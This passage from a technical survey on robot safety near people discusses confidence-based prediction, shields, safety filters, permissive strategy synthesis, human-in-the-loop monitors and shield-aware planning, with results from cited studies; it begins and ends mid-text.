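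The walker from the temperature example shows how this could work. At the low temperature, her modelled chance of going straight was 88 per cent, and she had almost no chance of turning right, towards the robot. At the high temperature, she had a 46 per cent chance of going straight and a 17 per cent chance of turning right. Suppose the robot initially considers both temperatures equally likely, and she faces the same choice at every step. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each temperature by the probability of her action at that temperature. After she goes straight three times, the low temperature has a weight of about 88 per cent, and the predicted chance of a right turn has fallen from 8 to 2 per cent. If she then turns right, nearly all the weight moves to the high temperature, and the predicted chance of another right turn rises to 17 per cent.

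The robot becomes cautious only after the person does something surprising, and its confidence is highest just before that. Three ordinary steps are little evidence of whether someone will suddenly turn round. Low confidence also means only that the model predicts the person's behaviour badly, and doesn't identify what the person is doing.

The robot must also work out quickly where the person could go whenever its confidence in its predictions changes. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) treat confidence as an extra part of the state and compute the set of reachable places for different confidence values in advance. While driving, the car looks up the set for its current confidence and adjusts its plan. They demonstrated this in simulated driving with a neural network that predicts people's movements. The method saves computing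 time on the road but requires a larger computation beforehand.

A similar update works for an operator whose condition the robot can't observe. The drone model by Feng and colleagues assumed that an operator is tired after a fixed number of pictures. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022), the operator may tire at any time, and the system infers her state from her results. She takes a good picture with probability 0.9 when alert and 0.3 when tired, while the autopilot succeeds with probability 0.6. So the operator should take the next picture if she is more likely to be alert than tired.

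Suppose the system believes with 80 per cent probability that she is alert, and she takes a bad picture. That probability falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.36,$$

so the autopilot is more likely to succeed with the next one. Over 2,000 simulated missions, Costen and colleagues found that this system used less petrol on average than one that assumed a fixed tiring time. In that comparison, the model had the correct average tiring rate. The update can correct a wrong belief about her current state, but it relies on the 0.9 and the 0.3 being right.

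### People who adapt to the robot

Data collected before the robot arrived may no longer describe how people behave, because the robot can change their behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) formally defines a robot's strategy as influential if it earns more reward than the robot's original strategy and the person behaves differently in response. In one example, an autonomous car merges in front of an aggressive driver, who then starts to drive defensively.

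The effect can also make a robot less safe. If the doorway robot nearly always waits, people may learn to walk out without looking, and the probability of someone stepping out could rise from 0.06 to 0.12. If the robot usually goes, people may learn to look first, and the probability could fall.

Guarantees against an adversary cover such learning, because a person's strategy $\tau$ may depend on everything that has happened so far. A robust MDP covers it as long as people stay within the assumed range, since its opponent may use the whole history to choose a new distribution from that range at every step. With a range of 0.04 to 0.08, a drift to 0.08 keeps the risk within 0.1. A drift to 0.12 raises it to about 0.15, however many observations the range was based on, because they were all made before people adapted.

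*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that people may come to see a robot as unsafe even when it satisfies every constraint on its actions, because trust and social norms shift as people and robots adapt to each other. It concludes that fixed thresholds are not enough for long-term interaction. For instance, a worker may accept a robot arm passing at half a metre until it startles her once, then want twice that distance even though the collision risk has not changed.

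After people have got used to the robot, a designer can collect new data and compute a new strategy. But the robot then behaves differently, and people may adapt again. If they step out more often because the robot waits, the new data will show a higher risk and favour even more waiting.

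## How much performance does each approach cost?

Protection can make a robot slower or keep it from finishing its task. Researchers measure this loss of performance in several ways, and which method loses the least can depend on the measure.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a workshop by one of four routes. Route A takes 10 seconds, B takes 12, C takes 14 and D takes 20. Only A is unsafe, because it passes behind a workbench where someone may step back into the robot's path. Shield 1 is built from an overcautious model, so it blocks B as well as A. Shield 2 blocks everything except B, because its designer had no time to check C and D.

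| Measure | Shield 1 | Shield 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost against the best safe strategy (B) | 2 seconds | None |
| Time lost against an unprotected robot (A) | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Share of actions blocked | 50% | 75% |
| Interventions in 100 trips while the agent picks routes at random | 50 | 75 |
| Interventions in 100 trips once it has learned the best permitted route | 0 | 0 |

The robot is faster with Shield 2, although that shield blocks more actions and intervenes more often during training. After training, neither shield intervenes, but Shield 1 still adds 2 seconds to each trip.

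An unprotected robot is also a poor baseline if the comparison ignores its accidents. If one trip in five on route A ended in a collision that stopped work for a minute, route A would take 22 seconds on average, and both shields would save time.

How much the classical shield slows the robot compared with the best safe strategy depends on how much risk the specification allows. At the two doorways, the robot took 6 steps with the shield. If the specification forbids any risk, no strategy is faster. If it allows a risk of 0.1, the best strategy takes 2.61 steps, which is 3.39 fewer than with the shield.

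For a synthesised strategy, the designer can read the performance loss off a trade-off curve before the robot runs, as in the pavement study. For a monitor, the total delay is the number of times the fallback takes over multiplied by the delay each time. The doorway monitor raised an alarm with probability 0.144, and each alarm added 2 steps, for an average of about 0.29 extra steps per doorway. False alarms caused about 0.19 of those 0.29 steps, so a better sensor could make the robot faster without making it less safe.

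### Shields that speed up learning

Shielding did not seem to reduce performance in the first experiments with shielded learning agents. Alshiekh and colleagues tried four tasks, and the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four. In the water tank task, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, an arcade game, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's performance stayed the same.

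The fourth task used two grid worlds, where the details of the shield affected performance. In one grid, a robot had to visit two regions while another character circled the centre. The only version of the agent that found the best path submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Agents that submitted a single action, or received penalties for blocked actions, ended up with a worse path.

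A shield only removes options, so it cannot raise the highest reward an agent could earn. If a shielded agent ends up with more reward than an unshielded one on the same task, it is because the shield made learning easier, and the unshielded agent did not find the best policy in the training time it had.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) showed how a shield can help an agent learn. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid of hidden traps. It saw only part of its surroundings, so it had to keep track of where it might be. Moving at random, it hit a trap after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. An agent learns little until it has received the reward at the exit a few times, and the shield let it survive long enough to reach it.

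The effect can be small, however. In another task, an agent had to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. An agent moving at random succeeded about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. The shield seldom restricted the agent, and the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway, so trained agents received only slightly more reward with it.

More recently, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* described a drone that delivered parcels while a second drone, modelled as an adversary, tried to hit it. Over five training runs, the unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent needed only a fraction of the training time and never collided.

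Comparisons between protected and unprotected agents are easy to get wrong. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning from their original code. They found that some studies had started the protected agents from easier positions or tuned only the protected agents' settings. Some let the simulation continue after a crash, so the unprotected agents also had to learn to recover from crashes. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. A faster learning curve is therefore weak evidence unless both agents had the same starting positions, tuning and number of runs.

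### When avoiding risk costs reward

A second experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with the drone that flies among buildings in gusty wind, shows that allowing no risk reduces performance. In each cell, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. The shield limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5 per cent.

With a limit of 3 or 5 per cent, the drone flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unprotected drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward. With a limit of zero, it flew round the building and earned less than with either other limit.

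The detour may lower the reward because of the specification rather than a fault in the shield. If any risk of a crash is unacceptable, flying round may be the best safe route. To find out whether a better shield would help, a designer has to compare the drone's reward with that of the best strategy under the same limit.

Deadlines can make the performance loss much larger. Carr and colleagues simulated a rover that had to cross a grid without running out of energy, and whose movements were uncertain. The shield made the rover go back and recharge just before it could stray too far from a charging station, so it might need several attempts to get across.

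In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal. The unshielded rover often arrived in under 13 steps by risking moves that could go wrong, though it sometimes ran out of energy. The shielded rover's disadvantage faded in longer episodes because it had time for more attempts. A hospital robot with an urgent delivery could face the same problem if its shield makes it wait whenever somebody might enter the corridor. An average over long runs would not show how often such a robot is late.

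### What happens when the protection is switched off

An agent can earn plenty of reward behind a shield and still perform poorly without it. The Snake agents trained with a shield, for instance, won fewer games once the shield was removed than the agent trained without one. The shield had replaced every dangerous move during training, so they had never experienced what those moves led to.

Hamilton and colleagues studied this dependence on a larger scale. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using runtime assurance. This is their name for protection that monitors a system and intervenes when it is about to become unsafe. They trained ten agents for each combination of settings and tested each agent 100 times, with and without the protection.

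The docking task resembles driving towards a person, in that the spacecraft had to slow down as it approached its target. It started 100 to 150 metres away, and its speed limit was 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.2 for every 100 metres remaining. The table shows how often agents succeeded after training with a fallback controller that took over at the last moment. All the agents used PPO, a common learning algorithm.

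| Task | Penalty when the fallback took over | Success with protection | Success without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the agents that had trained without penalties scored an average of 2.02 points with protection and −22.39 without it. The penalty for crashing or leaving the area is only 1 point, so most of the loss must come from penalties for speeding. These agents had relied on the fallback to keep them within the speed limit.

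Some of the ten agents became dependent and others did not, although they differed only in the random numbers used in training. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

The best agents overall trained without protection and received penalties for real violations. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. If the agent must also be safe while it learns, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using protection and penalising the agent whenever the protection intervenes.

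Hamilton and colleagues also compared last-moment switching to a fallback controller with a filter that changes the agent's command as little as possible. With the filter, agents succeeded at docking earlier in training but needed more data to reach a high reward, so even minimal corrections can slow learning. The researchers think these agents needed more data because the filter steers them away from the limits sooner, which makes their experience less varied. Last-moment switching with a safe region computed in advance produced the agents that performed best when run without protection.

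Carr and colleagues tested whether an agent can manage without its shield after training with it. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, they either removed the shield at once or gradually lowered the probability of applying it. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
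|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal worked far better, and the agents kept nearly all the reward they had earned with the shield. Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are too strict, in settings where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. Even 27 violations are too many if they are collisions with people.

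*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a more recent example of a policy that benefits from protection. Its agents chose a control command and how long to wait before sending the next one, since longer waits save communication. Without the protection and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a task with a pole balanced on a cart, and a measure of the system's deviation from its target tripled on a task with a small quadcopter.

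In another variant, with a fixed wait, the protection intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps while the agent balanced a pendulum, and the system behaved like a standard hand-designed controller. A protected robot's good score can therefore come mostly from its fallback, which is one reason to report the number of interventions alongside the reward.

The simplest way to handle dependence is to leave the protection on, as most shield designers intend. Dependence still matters if the protection fails, for example because a sensor breaks or a person does something the model excludes. The robot then has only its learned policy, which may never have had to avoid anyone.

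### Can protection be free in the long run?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. It proves that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce reward in the long run. A safety filter does the job of a post-shield but can also work with continuous positions and speeds.

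Their proof starts from the equivalent of a shield's winning region. For each state $s$ in this region, $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions certain to keep the agent inside it. A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves every action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ unchanged and replaces every other action with one from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The alley shield would be such a filter if it replaced each blocked action with an allowed one.

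The agent trains with the filter in place, as though the filter were part of its surroundings. Let $r$ be the immediate reward, $V(s')$ the value of the next state, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best value the agent can achieve by choosing freely is then equal to the best value it could achieve by choosing only safe actions:

$$\max_{a\in A}\bigl\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\bigr\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\bigr\}.$$

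The two sides are equal because the filter turns every choice into a safe action and leaves each safe action available. In the workshop, a perfect filter might replace route A with B. The agent's four choices would then take 12, 12, 14 and 20 seconds, so the fastest would take 12 seconds, the same as the fastest of B, C and D. Since the equation holds in every state, the best long-run values are equal too.

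Oh and colleagues conclude that the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever it tries, and that learning algorithms still settle on a good policy, as they do behind a shield, provided they explore enough. They also conclude that if the learned policy is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter, the robot's behaviour is within the same margin of the best policy that is never unsafe.

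The workshop example also shows what "sufficiently permissive" means. Shield 1 blocks the best safe route, so the robot loses 2 seconds per trip however long it trains. Shield 2 blocks two harmless routes but leaves the best one open, so the robot loses no time. A perfect filter is therefore enough to avoid a long-run loss of performance, but it isn't always necessary.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car. In one task it drove past four pillars to a goal, and in the other it drove as fast as possible round a circle inside a square wall. They ran each method five times. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could stop without crashing.

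The simulating filter prevented every violation in both tasks, while the neural-network filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Agents with either filter ended up with at least as much reward as unfiltered agents. On the circle, agents with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned the highest reward, presumably because a car trying to go fast there would otherwise keep hitting the wall. Agents trained with another method, which limits violations on average without blocking actions, earned much less reward in the same training time.

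These results support the practical claim, but the conditions were favourable. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the neural-network filter on each task and used the one with the best combination of reward and safety. The pillars and walls also did not move, so a stopped car stayed safe.

### Which of the premises hold near people?

The proof assumes that there is at least one state from which the robot can stay safe forever. Near people, this depends on what counts as unsafe. Someone can walk into a robot that is standing still, so the alley would have no safe state without its doorway. Designers usually avoid the problem by forbidding only collisions in which the robot is moving. The assumption then holds, because the robot can stop, but the guarantee no longer covers contact while the robot is standing still.

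A perfect filter is harder to obtain, because it must block an action exactly when a person could make it unsafe. A designer who assumes that people may move at 2 metres per second in any direction will block some actions that are safe near real people. The robot then loses performance permanently, as it does behind Shield 1. If the designer assumes a lower speed, the filter may let an unsafe action through. Oh and colleagues point out that exact computation is practical only up to about six continuous dimensions, while their car had at least 40 sensor readings. A robot arm with six joints has twelve dimensions from its joint positions and speeds alone, not counting those needed for the person.

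The proof also requires the probabilities in the environment to stay the same, although people change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. The filter, like a classical shield, depends only on which movements are possible, so the robot stays safe even if some of them become more common. But a policy that earned the most reward last month may no longer do so.

Starting in a safe state is easy to arrange, for instance by switching the robot on when nobody is near. Requiring rewards to be bounded is not a problem in practice either.

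Even if every premise held, the theorem would cover only part of what people usually mean by performance loss, because it measures loss against the best zero-risk policy. By that measure, the classical shield at the doorways loses nothing, although a designer who accepted a small risk could have a much faster robot.

The result also concerns only the end of training, and Oh and colleagues leave the question of how long training takes to future work. Slow learning takes up computing time in a simulator and working hours in a real workshop.

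Finally, the agent has to train with the filter in place. If an engineer adds a filter to a finished controller, the two may conflict. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them, so the system swung back and forth. For example, a robot whose controller always drives at 1.5 metres per second might speed up whenever the fallback releases it and brake again moments later. A monitor added to an existing robot usually has to work with a controller built without it.

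### A robot arm beside a worker

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured how much a shield reduces performance. They simulated a six-jointed robot arm on a workbench. A simulated person, animated from motion-capture data, walked up to the bench and worked there with a wrench. The arm had to reach a given position without hitting the person while the arm was moving.

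The learning agent chose an intermediate target every 200 milliseconds. The shield checked the arm's motion every 4 milliseconds, and each check took about half a millisecond on a laptop. As in the fail-safe design for cars, the arm continued along its path only if it could still stop afterwards before anyone could reach it. The check covered every place the person's body could be by then, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.

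The faster the arm can stop, the less room it needs. In normal operation, the joints turned at up to 2 radians per second and changed speed at no more than 2 radians per second squared, which is gentle on the motors. Stopping from full speed at that rate takes one second, and a person's hand could travel 2 metres in that time. For emergency stops, Thumm and Althoff allowed 10 radians per second squared, which cuts the stopping time to about 0.2 seconds and the hand's travel to 0.4 metres. Harder braking therefore lets the arm work much closer to the person under the same guarantee, although these figures ignore the short time that the brakes need to build up.

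In the first experiment, the target position was random. The shielded and the unprotected agent trained for 6,000 episodes each.

| Result with random targets | Unprotected agent | Shielded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Moving arm hit the person | About 20% | None |
| Person walked into the stationary arm | Not reported | About 10% |
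| Ran out of time | Not reported | About 25% |

The shield prevented all the dangerous collisions without lowering the final success rate, although the unprotected agent learned slightly faster. Thumm and Althoff found that the person had blocked the way to most of the targets the shielded agent missed. Even a better policy could not have reached those targets in time, so the shield did not cause most of these failures.

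In the second experiment, the person always stood in the shortest path but never blocked the target. The unprotected agent hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. It failed at the task because it never learned to go round the person, as the shielded agent did. Each collision ended the episode, so the unprotected agent had few chances to discover the longer path. Thumm and Althoff tried large penalties for collisions and more frequent decisions, but neither worked.

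Compared with an unprotected agent, this shield did not reduce task success in one experiment and greatly increased it in the other. The paper does not report how often the shield stopped the arm or how much longer a successful movement took. Both would matter in a factory, where an arm that stops ten times on the way to its target may be too slow to be useful.

The simulated person also repeated a single recording, shifted by up to 20 centimetres and delayed by up to a second. The success rates depend on this recording, since an agent could learn where this particular person usually stands. A real worker might also react to the arm, for example by stepping aside or leaning over it to see why it had stopped. The guarantee doesn't depend on the recording, because it covers any movement within the speed limit.

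### What would a direct comparison show?

These experiments compare protected agents with unprotected ones, or one kind of protection with another. None tests a synthesised strategy, a shield and a monitor on the same task with people, so they don't show how many seconds a factory would save by choosing one approach over another.

Some of the ranking follows from the definitions. Suppose all three approaches use the same correct model and the same sensors, and the specification forbids any risk. If the model also contains the task and its rewards, synthesis finds the best safe strategy directly. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent behind a perfect shield can eventually do equally well, but it has to learn first. A monitor with a fallback can at best match them, because it must keep the robot in states from which its particular fallback controller can protect it.

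The alley shows how much the choice of fallback can matter. Nine of its 20 states are in the winning region. Suppose the fallback controller can only make the robot stand still. The person can walk into every cell of the alley, so standing still is safe only in the four states where the robot is in the doorway. A monitor with this fallback would never let the robot leave the doorway, so the robot would deliver nothing.

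Now suppose the fallback drives to the doorway by the shortest path and stays there. From each of the nine winning states, the robot gets to the doorway before the person can reach it, so the monitor can allow everything that the shield allows. The monitor previously prevented the robot from doing the task at all, and changing the fallback removes that loss completely, with the same person, sensors and main controller.

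The ranking can also change when the approaches have different information. The monitor at the doorways performed better than the synthesised strategy because it had an extra sensor. A shielded agent can learn the water tank's energy use, which a designer would have to know in advance to synthesise a strategy.

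## How can the approaches be combined?

A designer who knows the safety rules but not the running costs can combine synthesis with shielding. A program synthesises a set of acceptable strategies, and a learning agent can then find the cheapest one by trial and error. Other combinations pair a synthesised controller with a monitor, or a shield with a planner that accounts for it. Each combination keeps only some of the guarantees of its parts.

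### A set of strategies for the learner

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) synthesises permissive strategies, called multi-strategies, which allow one or more actions in each state. A multi-strategy is sound if the specification holds whichever allowed actions the robot takes and whatever its environment does.

In one example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The first robot should reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5, so the permissive strategy allows both and blocks only one action, a move north at one location. If the limit rises to 16 moves, the strategy can allow that action too. The strategy guarantees a limit on average travel time, which a classical shield does not. If one of the allowed actions becomes unavailable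 during the run, the robot may still have another.

Merging safe strategies can produce a set that allows an unsafe one. At the two doorways, with a risk limit of 0.1, the robot may go and then wait, wait and then go, or wait twice. A set that allows all three also allows going twice, which has a risk of 0.1164. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example, in which merging three safe strategies allows a fourth with a risk of 0.36, above the limit of 0.3.

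A permissive strategy for the doorways therefore has to block "go" at one of them. To decide which, Dräger and colleagues let the designer assign a penalty to each blocked action. If the penalty for blocking "go" is 2 points at the first doorway and 1 point at the second, the program blocks it at the second. The program can add up the penalties over all states or give more weight to states the robot is likely to reach.

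A permissive strategy looks the same as a pre-shield to a learning agent. Heck and colleagues describe the two as essentially the same mathematical object, provided that the shield uses only the current state and the policies make no random choices. They differ in how a program finds them. A per-step shield applies the same test to each action separately, whereas the search for a permissive strategy considers all states together, because whether "go" is acceptable at one doorway depends on what the strategy allows at the other. The permissive strategy's risk limit therefore holds for the whole run, but it excludes some safe strategies, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem for shields.

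### Why the largest set is hard to find

If the specification allows no risk, the largest set is easy to compute. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a safety game has at most one maximally permissive strategy. That strategy needs no memory, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

With a positive risk limit, allowing one risky action leaves less of the permitted risk for others. Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the most permissive strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Risky actions are like these items, since each one gives the learner more freedom but uses up some of the permitted risk.

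Even writing down all the forbidden combinations can be impractical. Junges and colleagues describe a chain of $n$ states with a bad state at the end. In each state, a cautious action ends the run safely half the time, while a bold action always moves on. They set the risk limit so that $n/2$ bold actions are just too many. Every choice of $n/2$ states is then a separate forbidden combination, and there are

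$$\binom{n}{n/2}\;\geq\;2^{n/2}$$

of them. For 20 states that is 184,756 combinations, and for 40 states about 138 billion. A strategy with memory could simply count its bold actions here, but most models have no such convenient rule.

In practice, a program does not need the largest set. The solvers that Dräger and colleagues use produce a series of sound permissive strategies, each more permissive than the last, so the designer can stop the computation early without losing the safety guarantee.

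### Learning inside the set

Junges and colleagues let an agent learn costs that are unknown in advance. In one test, a robot crosses a 5×5 grid while a janitor moves at random. The robot's fuel use depends on the floor surface, and it learns how much fuel a surface takes only by driving on it. It must also keep the risk of hitting the janitor to at most 0.1.

The program first computes a safe permissive strategy. The agent explores within it, records the costs and learns the lowest-cost policy it allows. The program then uses the recorded costs to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any strategy, safe or not. If the learned policy reaches that bound or its cost is acceptable to the designer, the program stops. Otherwise, it excludes the strategies it has already tried and computes another permissive strategy.

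The agent stays within the risk limit throughout, and if the program runs long enough, it finds the best safe strategy among those without memory or random choices. In the janitor test, which had 625 states and measured fuel use, the first set of strategies took 813 seconds to compute and already contained the best one, with a fuel use of 88.6. The program could not confirm this because its lower bound was 84. After 2,578 seconds and a second set, neither number had changed.

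The method did less well in a second test, with a robot explorer that had to keep in radio contact. The first set led to an energy use of 163.1. After seven sets and 1,319 seconds, energy use had fallen to 78.2, still above the optimum of 72.9. That model had only 1,495 states, so the method suits small problems whose probabilities are well known.

Uppaal Stratego, a tool for systems with clocks and random events, avoids the hard search by first treating the model as a game without probabilities. *SOS* (2019) describes how the tool computes a safe strategy for this game, which can allow several actions in each state. The tool then restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning to find an efficient strategy that takes only the allowed actions. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) applies the same workflow to ponds that hold back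 rainwater.

At the doorways, this tool would allow only waiting, as the classical shield does, so the learner would have nothing to decide. It also gives the same safety guarantee as that shield. The cost, however, depends on the probabilities and on how well the learning went, so it may be low but is not guaranteed to be.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) also has an agent learn an unknown reward inside a permissive strategy. It notes that a game can have several permissive strategies, so the best policy the agent can reach depends on which one the program extracts.

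### A controller that calls for help in time

Sometimes no strategy satisfies the specification whatever the environment does, but a person is available to take over. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, synthesise a controller for such cases together with a monitor that alerts the person. They take their requirements from an American road safety agency's description of cars that mostly drive themselves:

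- The monitor must base its alert on what has already happened, without relying on predictions.
- It should call on the driver as little as possible, weighing the chance of a failure against the burden of taking over.
- It must sound the alert at least $T$ steps before any state in which the specification could fail, where $T$ is the driver's response time.
- The automatic controller must behave correctly until the alert, and for another $T-1$ steps while the driver gets ready.

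The program first works out how the environment could force a failure. It represents this as a graph in which each arrow is a move by the environment that leads closer to a failure. It removes the states that are fewer than $T$ steps from a failure, since an alert there would come too late. Then it looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that it can cut so that no path leads from the start to a failure.

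An arrow's cost is $p\,\ell/c$, where $c$ is the number of moves the environment can make at the arrow's start, $\ell$ is the number of steps from there to the nearest failure, and $p$ is a penalty that the designer chooses. The cost is lower when there are many possible moves because the dangerous one is less likely, so an alert there will rarely disturb the driver. A more distant failure raises the cost because the driver would have to stay in control for longer.

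Cutting a move means assuming that the environment will not make it. The program synthesises a controller that is correct under these assumptions, and the monitor raises an alert as soon as one of them fails.

In the driving example, car A must follow car B along a two-lane road divided into squares. A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. A third car, C, is one square behind A in the other lane and can cut in between them, so no controller can guarantee that A keeps B in sight. For $T=1$, the program found three conditions for an alert. Together they amount to alerting the driver if C moves forward two squares, or one square while B stays where it is. As long as C does neither, the automatic controller satisfies the whole specification.

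Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If each step lasted half a second, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would need $T=5$, and the monitor would have to react to much earlier and less specific signs of trouble. The theorem also requires the car to start at least $T$ steps from any possible failure.

The guarantee ends when the driver takes over. In a Simplex design, the fallback is a controller proved safe, but here it is a person, and the model includes only that person's response time. The proof does not cover a driver who takes over in time and then makes a mistake. Li and colleagues suggest that the system keep monitoring after the handover and tell the driver when the system could safely resume control.

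### Shielding only where the policy needs it

A shield normally checks every decision, even where the learned policy would have been safe without it. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting slowdown. In Particle World, a simple navigation task, simulated agents took 31 to 40 times as long with a shield as without one, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions.

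Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on the task and selected the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would behave unsafely, so removing the shield would have been a mistake.

One approach is to find out before the run where a policy can go wrong. One program divides all possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to estimate which are safe. A second program, Marabou, tries to prove that the policy is safe for every input in those regions. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe. Because tens of thousands of small unsafe regions can remain, a third step merges neighbouring ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which takes extra time but does no harm. During the run, the shield is active only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

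| Measure | Particle World | Robot navigation without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with a full shield, compared with none | 31 to 40 times as long | 4.4 to 4.8 times as long |
| Running time with the selective shield, compared with none | 13 to 22 times as long | 1.5 to 3.6 times as long |
| Share of decisions the selective shield checked | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
| Running time saved | 41 to 65% | 21 to 71% |

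The absolute slowdown is so large partly because the shield had to enforce 1,000 formulas. The savings also vary widely between agents, and a designer can't know them before analysing the agent's policy.

In Particle World, the guarantee is as strong as with a full shield. For the navigation robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step to save time, so the unshielded regions are only probably safe. Where they used Marabou, it took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors.

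This shield is specific to the policy that the program analysed, whereas an ordinary shield works with any policy. If the agent continues to learn, someone has to repeat the analysis. Both tasks involved avoiding obstacles, and a region covering every possible position and speed of several people would be much harder to verify.

### Planning with the shield in mind

A planner that doesn't model its shield can keep choosing routes on which the shield has to intervene. Suppose a robot can pass close to a worker in 10 seconds or go round her in 13. If she steps towards it on the close route, the shield brakes hard and the robot loses 8 seconds. A planner that leaves out this delay always takes the close route. If she steps towards the robot half the time, that route takes $10+0.5\times8=14$ seconds on average, so going round is faster. If she does so only one time in five, the average is 11.6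 seconds and the close route is faster.

Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, build this reasoning into the planner. Let $x_k$ be the positions and speeds at step $k$, $b_k$ the robot's beliefs about what the person intends, $\phi$ the shield and $\ell$ the cost of an action. Leaving aside a term for the final state, the planner looks for the strategy $\sigma$ that achieves

$$\min_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell\bigl(x_k,\;\phi(x_k,\sigma(x_k,b_k))\bigr)\right].$$

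The planner calculates cost from the action that the shield lets through, so a plan's cost includes any expected emergency manoeuvre. The robot updates its beliefs as it watches the person, and the planner takes into account that it will have more information in a few seconds. For example, it can stay behind a car until the driver's intention is clear.

An exact solution can be computed only for the simplest problems. Hu and colleagues therefore have the planner search a small tree of possible futures, with at most 70 nodes, and favour those in which the shield would act differently. The search took 60 milliseconds on average on a laptop, fast enough for a car that makes a new decision every 200 milliseconds.

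They tested the method in simulation on a motorway, where the car had to overtake a human driver, and at a junction. Each scenario had 50 trials, with the human driver's movements taken from recordings of real traffic. On the motorway, the shield kept the cars at least 5.5 metres apart lengthwise or 2 metres sideways. The comparison planner had the same shield and predictions, and a penalty for getting too close, but it did not anticipate the shield's interventions.

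The new planner reduced the cost of driving by at least 16 per cent on average and triggered the shield less often on the motorway. The recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, so Hu and colleagues ran another 50 trials with a simulated driver who could. Their planner still did better, although its model assumed that drivers ignore the car.

This design uses worst-case assumptions for safety and predictions of likely behaviour for performance. If the predictions are wrong, the car drives less efficiently, but the shield's guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on them. However, Hu and colleagues assume that the car can observe everyone's position accurately, and planning around several people at once is still too slow to do in real time.

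### When a person gives the commands

In shared control, a person and a program steer the same machine, such as a wheelchair. In 2016, Nils Jansen, Murat Cubuktepe and Ufuk Topcu proposed blending the two. If the person chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\sigma_h(s,a)$ and the program with probability $\sigma_r(s,a)$, the machine takes it with probability

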